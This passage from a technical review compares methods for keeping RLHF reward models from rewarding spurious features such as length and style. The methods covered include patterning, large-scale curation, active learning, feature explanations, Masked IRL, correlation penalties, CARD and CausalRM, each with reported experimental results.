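The weights also worked for other models in the same family. Training reward models from Gemma 2 2B and 27B with these weights, without computing new susceptibilities, raised accuracy on Hard comparisons by 16.0 and 13.6 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose by only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The weights therefore capture more about how Gemma models learn from these pairs than about the pairs themselves. Reusing them avoids recomputing the susceptibilities, which took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips.

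### Whether patterning removes the style bias or offsets it

The fall on Easy comparisons isn't in itself evidence of failure. The original model scored 70.6% when styles matched. If it had kept that ability and stopped using style, it would have scored about 70.6% on all three parts, losing 17 points on Easy and gaining 28 on Hard. The actual scores, 73.6% on Easy and 56.6% on Hard, seem to show a partial shift in this direction. But these overall figures are averages across subjects whose results differed greatly.

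| Subject | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Maths | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Harmful requests | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

The bias towards richer style didn't change on code and fell by nearly half, in log-odds, on maths. It reversed on both kinds of safety question, where the new model does better when the plainer answer is right.

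Patterning appears to work best on Chat, where the Easy and Hard scores are almost equal, but both are about nine points below the score for matched styles. A model that ignored style should do equally well on all three. This model may still react to style, favouring richer answers in some comparisons and plainer ones in others, so that the errors balance. Alternatively, short and detailed answers may be harder to compare because they also differ in content. The results for the other subjects make the first explanation more plausible, and overall patterning seems to have offset the bias more than it removed it.

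The collapse on harmless requests shows how an offset can go wrong. The right answer to these requests is a full reply, and the wrong one is a refusal, which is usually short. Wang and colleagues found 2,112 similar training pairs, in which the winner was more than twice as long as a rejected refusal. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27, and 27% of them had negative weights, which taught the new model to prefer the refusal. Most of the pairs came from one dataset, WildGuard, and almost all of those had harmless prompts that looked harmful.

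The researchers then restored the weight of these pairs to 1 and retrained. The fall on Easy comparisons for harmless requests shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the overall gain on Hard was still 14.6 points. This is good evidence that the reweighting had treated a justified preference for a helpful answer as a preference for length.

They also tried a more detailed target, with separate losses for each of the five rows in the table. It largely preserved performance on harmless requests, where accuracy on Easy comparisons fell by only 1.7 points. The overall gain on Hard was smaller, at 10.2 points, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points. It also swapped the labels of 18% of the pairs, overruling a lot of human judgements to improve results on one benchmark.

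### Curation at a large scale

Companies more often improve preference data by collecting many more pairs and discarding the bad ones. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* models, for example, learned from 26 million pairs that people and language models had selected from a pool of 40 million. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the older Skywork data, which has about 75,000 usable pairs. Their model can be compared with a *Skywork-Reward-V2* model that also started from Llama 3.1 8B.

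| Training data for Llama 3.1 8B | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 75,000 pairs | 86.2% | 71.5% | 46.6% |
| 26 million curated pairs | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

Unlike patterning, the larger dataset improved all three scores. The second model is much better at recognising correct answers: when styles match, the log-odds of choosing the right answer rise from 0.9 to 2.9. But richer style in the wrong answer still lowers the log-odds by about 1.1 for both models, and richer style in the right answer raises them by 0.9 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. The second model does well on Hard comparisons mainly because correctness now affects its choices more than style does.

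This agrees with the theory that a model relies less on length when it detects accuracy better. It also suggests that the second model will still fail on questions too difficult for it to judge, where its scores could again depend on style. The two datasets differ in size, sources and selection, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from discarding bad pairs.

### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

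Active learning chooses new pairs before anyone labels them. In the example with accuracy, length and tone, two comparisons left two rewards that fit equally well, one based on accuracy and one on length and tone together. If both are equally likely to be the right one, we can calculate how much a further label would tell us:

| New pair | Expected information from one label |
|---|---|
| Another pair like the first two | 0 bits |
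| An accurate response against an inaccurate one with the same length and tone | 0.04 bits |
| A short, hesitant, accurate response against a long, confident, inaccurate one | 0.30 bits |

The opposed pair is about seven times as informative as the matched one, because the two rewards make opposite predictions about it. An active learner could find it without knowing which feature was spurious, by looking for pairs on which the remaining candidate rewards disagree.

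Many methods use a simpler rule and request labels for pairs where the current model's prediction is close to 50%. That works in this example, since gradient descent on the first two pairs gives weights that score the opposed responses equally. But a prediction of 50% can also mean that the two responses are equally good, and a biased model may assign high probability to the wrong response in the pairs that would correct it. *Selective Tie Learning* instead picks the ties for which the model's prediction is furthest from 50%, which it can do because the pairs are already known to be ties. Moya and colleagues note that active methods for preference data usually aim to save labels or reduce uncertainty, not to remove a spurious feature.

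The experiments with robots and grid worlds give only modest support for actively choosing examples. Chance could explain the improvement in the grid worlds, and new comparisons during training didn't fix the robots' reward. Both results came from small networks trained from scratch, which may lack the features that a well-chosen label would reinforce.

### What developers have to know in advance

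Moya and colleagues distinguish between cases where developers know the spurious feature, can list some candidates, or have no idea what it is. The methods differ in how much of this knowledge they need.

| Method | Does someone have to name the spurious feature? |
|---|---|
| Opposed pairs written on purpose | Yes |
| Ties made by editing | Yes, or at least a list of candidates |
| Ties that annotators find | No, but only features that differ within the ties lose weight |
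| Ties from other prompts | No |
| Selecting ties by margin | Not to rank the ties, though the researchers built their pools around a known feature |
| Patterning | No, but it needs a benchmark that separates the feature from quality |
| Active choice of comparisons | No, but the candidate rewards must disagree about the feature |

Methods that don't require naming the spurious features are attractive because a large model could pick up far more of them than anyone could list. These methods are also harder to check. To test whether ties have reduced the weight on a feature, someone has to think of that feature and build examples in which it varies but quality doesn't.

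## Experiments that ask for reasons or constrain the model

Developers can also try to learn more from each comparison without changing the responses being compared. Annotators usually have some idea why they prefer one answer, so developers can ask for the reason, which an ordinary label doesn't record. For example, naming the one feature that matters out of 16,000 could replace at least 87 noisy labels. Developers can also restrict which features the reward model can use, which requires no extra work from annotators. Both approaches add information that the labels don't contain, and that information can be wrong.

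### Treating silence as evidence

Someone who chooses a mushroom "for its colour and shape" probably doesn't care what it weighs. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used this inference to create additional training examples. They asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred and which features mattered, and treated any feature left out as irrelevant to that choice. They then swapped the values of the omitted features between the two mushrooms and kept the same preference label.

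In the simplest example, two numbers describe each mushroom. A person prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) and gives only the first number, which might measure poison, as the reason. Swapping the second number between the mushrooms creates a new pair in which (0, 2) is preferred to (10, 1). Mushrooms in the main task have six features. If a person names one feature and the mushrooms differ in the other five, swapping different combinations of those five can produce 31 new pairs from a single answer.

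Each swap creates an opposed pair that nobody had to find or label. In the earlier example with accuracy, length and tone, two comparisons with differences (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) were consistent with a reward that ignored accuracy. If the annotator had given accuracy as the reason both times, swapping would have added (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). The reward that ignores accuracy ranks both new pairs wrongly, and gradient descent from zero would now put all the weight on accuracy.

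The method also asks about each feature separately, such as which mushroom has the better colour. The full loss is

(1 − β) × (loss on whole mushrooms) + β × (loss on single features)

Both losses use the Bradley–Terry formula, and β = 0.5 worked best. The second loss requires the reward to be a sum of separate scores for each feature.

With simulated users, the full method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning. Its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. Removing either the swaps or the feature questions slowed learning somewhat. The method also did better than ordinary comparisons on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 identified the relevant features from people's messy descriptions.

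Peng and colleagues then tested the mushroom task on 36 people, 12 for each kind of question, and found similar gains. People who answered feature questions took longer than people who only compared mushrooms. People who answered feature questions and also described their reasons did not take significantly longer than those who only compared. This is odd, because they had to do everything the feature-question group did. Chance differences between groups of 12 could explain it, so the study is weak evidence that giving reasons takes little effort.

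The researchers also gave participants a reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score from it, so the participants weren't expressing their own tastes. The study shows that people can report a rule they have been given, but not that they know why they prefer one chatbot response to another.

### Editing what the model has inferred

A student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably does so for the small classes rather than because Brown comes first alphabetically, but a Bradley–Terry model has no built-in reason to favour the first explanation. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) use a language model to supply that reason, then let people correct the result.

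The language model first writes reasons for choosing each option in a series of pairs. It condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films, and labels which options have more of each. A regression then finds the direction in a 4,096-number embedding that best matches each dimension. The preference model learns one weight per dimension instead of 4,096.

After each choice, the system shows what it has inferred on three dimensions, for example that the person likes emotional depth. In one version, people keep or remove each inference. In another, they can change its strength on a five-level scale. The model then chooses the weights θ that minimise

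−Σ log σ(u·θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

Here u is the chosen option's value on each dimension minus the rejected option's, and θ̄ summarises the person's feedback. The last term pulls the weights towards what the person said, and μ sets how strongly.

The researchers tested this in two preregistered studies, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. The table shows the change in accuracy on choices the model had not seen.

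| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random directions | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding feedback: keep or remove inferences | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Adding feedback: change their strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Random directions are an easy baseline to beat. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which options vary most without using language, predicted film choices about as well as the named dimensions but did worse on dilemmas. The main advantage of the named dimensions is that people can read and correct them.

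Feedback helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, as a good prior should. But the original setting of μ gave feedback too much influence, and the accuracy gains in the table come from settings chosen afterwards by cross-validation. A new subject would need a pilot study to tune these settings. The method may also be less suited to chatbot responses, where its 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. The researchers did not test those dimensions on people.

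### When people misreport their reasons

People who could keep or remove inferences about their taste in films clearly preferred the resulting summary, even though it did not predict their choices any better. This may be partly because keeping an inference records a preference too coarsely, since changing an inference's strength did improve predictions. People may also describe the taste they would like to have. If someone claims to like serious dramas but picks comedies, the claim is scored as wrong, although it could be closer to what they want a recommender to learn.

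The effect of a wrong reason on Peng and colleagues' method depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose people care about brevity but forget to mention it in a fraction q of comparisons, chosen at random. Each omission adds a pair in which brevity points the other way. For small margins and uncorrelated features, this multiplies the weight on brevity by

(1 − q) / (1 + q)

Forgetting to mention brevity half the time therefore cuts its weight to a third. The loss is smaller if people mostly forget it when the two answers are about equally long, because swapping nearly equal values changes little. Peng and colleagues used only the values in each pair for a similar reason. Giving omitted features every possible value would treat a feature as irrelevant in general because one person didn't mention it once.

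A false reason can also improve the reward. Suppose an annotator picks the longer of two equally accurate answers and says it was more accurate. The method adds a second pair with the lengths swapped and the label unchanged. The two pairs push the length weight in opposite directions, so together they work like a tie and cancel the annotator's bias towards length. The false reason helps in this case because it names accuracy, which people mean to reward, even though length influenced the choice.

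Simulated feedback avoids these problems, which makes descriptions of features look more useful than they may be in practice. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and demonstrations, in ten simulated environments. Descriptions of features and preferences between such descriptions generally gave the best policies, although demonstrations did better on a swimming task. But each description gave the average true reward for a small group of similar states and actions, a number people can rarely supply. The usual comparison of two 50-step clips, by contrast, doesn't show which steps were good.

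### Instructions that say which features count

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses instructions to decide which parts of a demonstration the reward should depend on. Suppose a demonstration shows a robot carrying a mug around a laptop and past a person. The goal could be to avoid the laptop, stay near the person or follow a curved path. An instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" would show which one is intended.

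Their robot's state consists of 19 numbers, such as the positions of the gripper, laptop and person. GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. Training then adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises any change in the reward:

loss = demonstration loss + λ Σ |r(state with noise in one irrelevant number) − r(state)|

The penalty discourages the reward model from using the irrelevant numbers but doesn't prevent it. Setting those numbers to zero is simpler but throws away useful information if GPT-4o makes a mistake. Zeroing worked well with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's, while the penalty worked with both. A model that received the instruction but no mask needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as the one with the penalty.

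Marking too many numbers as relevant in the mask leaves some of the original ambiguity, but this is less harmful than marking too few, which trains the reward to ignore something that matters. With clear instructions, GPT-4o made only the less harmful error. It found every relevant number, but 21% of the numbers it marked as relevant weren't.

Instructions can also be ambiguous, such as "Stay away", which doesn't say what to avoid. GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points to infer what the person was avoiding. In a test with only three possible objects, its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The resulting masks missed 12% of the relevant numbers, so some of their mistakes were of the more harmful kind.

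The method also worked on a real robot arm with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts. Compared with the model that received only instructions, it reduced the loss from choosing a worse path by 45% with GPT-4o's masks and by 59% with perfect ones. But the method requires the state to be a list of meaningful numbers. A language model's internal features aren't labeled with their meanings, so methods for chatbots need another way to specify what the reward should ignore.

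### Penalising correlation with named features

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, measure the unwanted features directly. A program counts length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. The method assumes that changing these features should leave the reward unchanged. Its loss is

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σ corr(r, feature)²

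where K is close to 1 when the two responses have similar features and close to 0 when they differ. The first penalty therefore demands a larger margin when length can't explain the choice. Its effect is small, because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. When the scores are equal, it raises the push from a fully matched pair from 0.50 to at most 0.525. The second penalty discourages any correlation between the reward and the measured features within a training batch.

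A Llama-based reward model trained this way scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. On RM-Bench, its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Yet its accuracy fell from 90.6% on Easy comparisons to 76.3% on Normal and 46.9% on Hard. Richer style raised the log-odds of preferring the right answer by 1.1 when the right answer had it, and lowered them by 1.3 when the wrong answer did. The figures for an ordinary Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B were 1.0 and 1.2, so the penalties don't seem to have reduced the preference for style.

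A model's scores can have no overall correlation with length even when it scores the longer answer to each prompt higher. Suppose one prompt has answers of length 1 and 2, another has answers of length 3 and 4, and the four answers score 1, 2, 0.5 and 1.5 respectively. The correlation between score and length is zero, but the longer answer scores 1 point higher on both prompts. This may explain the RM-Bench scores, though Markdown formatting, which the method did not measure, could also have contributed.

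Removing the correlation can also create a new bias. If accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.5 across the batch, a reward for accuracy alone is correlated with length. To bring that correlation to zero, the model must give length a weight of −0.5 for every 1 on accuracy. The correlation penalty also discourages the reward from tracking helpfulness, because Ye and colleagues included helpfulness among the features they measured.

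### A guarantee that depends on independence

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can recover intended features from data under certain conditions. In the first version of the theorem, developers supply a measure S of the spurious feature, such as length. They define the intended features as the largest set of features that is statistically independent of S. If changes in S affect all the other features enough, a model that matches the data recovers the intended features, up to a reversible change in how it represents them.

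The method, called CARD, trains an encoder that splits each text into two lists of numbers, z_C for intended features and z_S for spurious ones. The loss is

reconstruction error + β × KL penalty + λ × dependence between z_C and S

Penalizing reconstruction error makes the two lists together preserve the text's content, and the KL penalty keeps them close to a chosen distribution that can vary with S. A small reward model then learns from z_C alone with the Bradley–Terry loss.

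If accurate answers tend to be longer, accuracy isn't independent of length, so it counts as spurious under the theorem and the guarantee doesn't protect it. Developers would need a measure that is related to length but not to accuracy, or data in which length and accuracy are already unrelated.

A second theorem does not require a measure of the spurious feature, but it does require several annotators whose rewards are weighted sums of features. It shows that the features they all use can be recovered. For example, if one annotator's reward depends on features 1 to 4 and another's on features 3 to 5, then features 3 and 4 can be recovered. The recovered features are the intended ones only if every annotator cares about all the intended features and no spurious feature influences all of them. If all the annotators slightly preferred length, it would be mistaken for an intended feature.

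The experiments test only the first version. In one, the reward model had to prefer the correct label, positive or negative, for shoe reviews. Positive reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The researchers then varied this association and recorded each model's lowest accuracy.

| Reward model | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 31% |
| CARD, using both lists | 55% |
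| CARD, using only z_S | 53% |
| CARD, using only z_C | 60% |

Most of the improvement over the ordinary model appeared even when the reward model could use both lists, so separating them accounts for only five points. Random guessing would score about 50%, and judging whether a shoe review is positive is easy, so 60% suggests the encoder lost much of the useful information. Ng and colleagues report a lowest accuracy of 63% for CARD and 47% for the ordinary model in a test where the preferred answer often began "Yes, you are right".

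### Separating features without naming them

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to separate intended from spurious features without a list of either. Their model, CausalRM, also splits its internal features into two parts. The reward depends only on the first, z_c. A second predictor tries to guess the preferred response from the other part, z_nc, while the encoder learns to make that guess fail. The encoder minimises

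preference loss + KL penalties on both parts + reconstruction error − loss of the second predictor

with a separate weight on each term after the first. The KL penalties limit how much information each part can hold.

This objective separates features that predict the label from features that don't, but spurious features can also predict the label. If preferred answers are usually longer, length helps the second predictor, so training pushes the encoder to remove length from z_nc. Keeping length in z_c then lowers the reconstruction error, and the reward can use it there. Yang and colleagues prove that the intended features are identifiable, but the proof requires data from environments in which the spurious features vary. It also requires z_c to be independent of the environment, which no term in the training objective enforces.

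The model nevertheless did well in a test with a planted feature. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. When only one answer in a training pair had the phrase, that answer was preferred 94% of the time. In the test, the phrase appeared equally often in preferred and rejected answers.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the test with the phrase |
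|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% |
| One compressed list of features | 66.8% |
| CausalRM without the second predictor | 67.3% |
| CausalRM | 70.6% |

A model that always chose the answer with the phrase when only one had it would score about 62%, so the ordinary model seems to have relied on the phrase almost completely, while CausalRM hardly used it. The objective doesn't explain this difference, because a model that predicted the training labels well should have used the phrase. Compressing the features accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The phrase is a stock opening, so the test provides little evidence about whether the model would reward agreement with a user's false belief.

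In another test, researchers changed only the final answer in solutions to maths problems. When they replaced a right answer with a wrong one, CausalRM's reward fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the ordinary model. When they replaced a wrong answer with the right one, it rose in 87% of cases, compared with 64%. CausalRM therefore seems to recognise correct answers better. A preference for answers that match the working can't explain the second result, because the correct answer no longer matched the faulty working above it.

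Its advantage was smaller on ordinary test pairs. Average accuracy rose from 67.9% to 70.1% on maths data similar to the training data, and from 83.0% to 85.6% on other maths datasets. Policies trained on its rewards solved 74.0% of the problems similar to the training data, compared with 67.8% for policies trained with the ordinary reward model and 72.5% for those trained with the best competing method.

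### When length matters

Length is a spurious feature in some conversations and an intended one in others. Suppose half of users ask for a detailed explanation and the other half for a one-sentence answer. A good reward should favour longer answers for the first group and shorter ones for the second.

A penalty on the overall correlation with length could allow this, because the two effects cancel across the batch. If three quarters of users wanted detail, the effects would no longer cancel, and the penalty would discourage a justified preference. CARD, with length as its measure S, would try to remove length from everything the reward model can use, even on prompts that ask for one sentence. CausalRM could keep length because length predicts the label, but it could keep a spurious preference for length for the same reason.

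Masked IRL handles this kind of change better because its mask depends on the instruction. The laptop's position counts when someone says to avoid the laptop, but not when they mention only the table. A similar method for chatbots could use a language model to determine from each prompt whether length should count. Developers would then depend on that model to infer what users want, and a short instruction such as "Explain this" may not show whether the user wants one sentence or ten.
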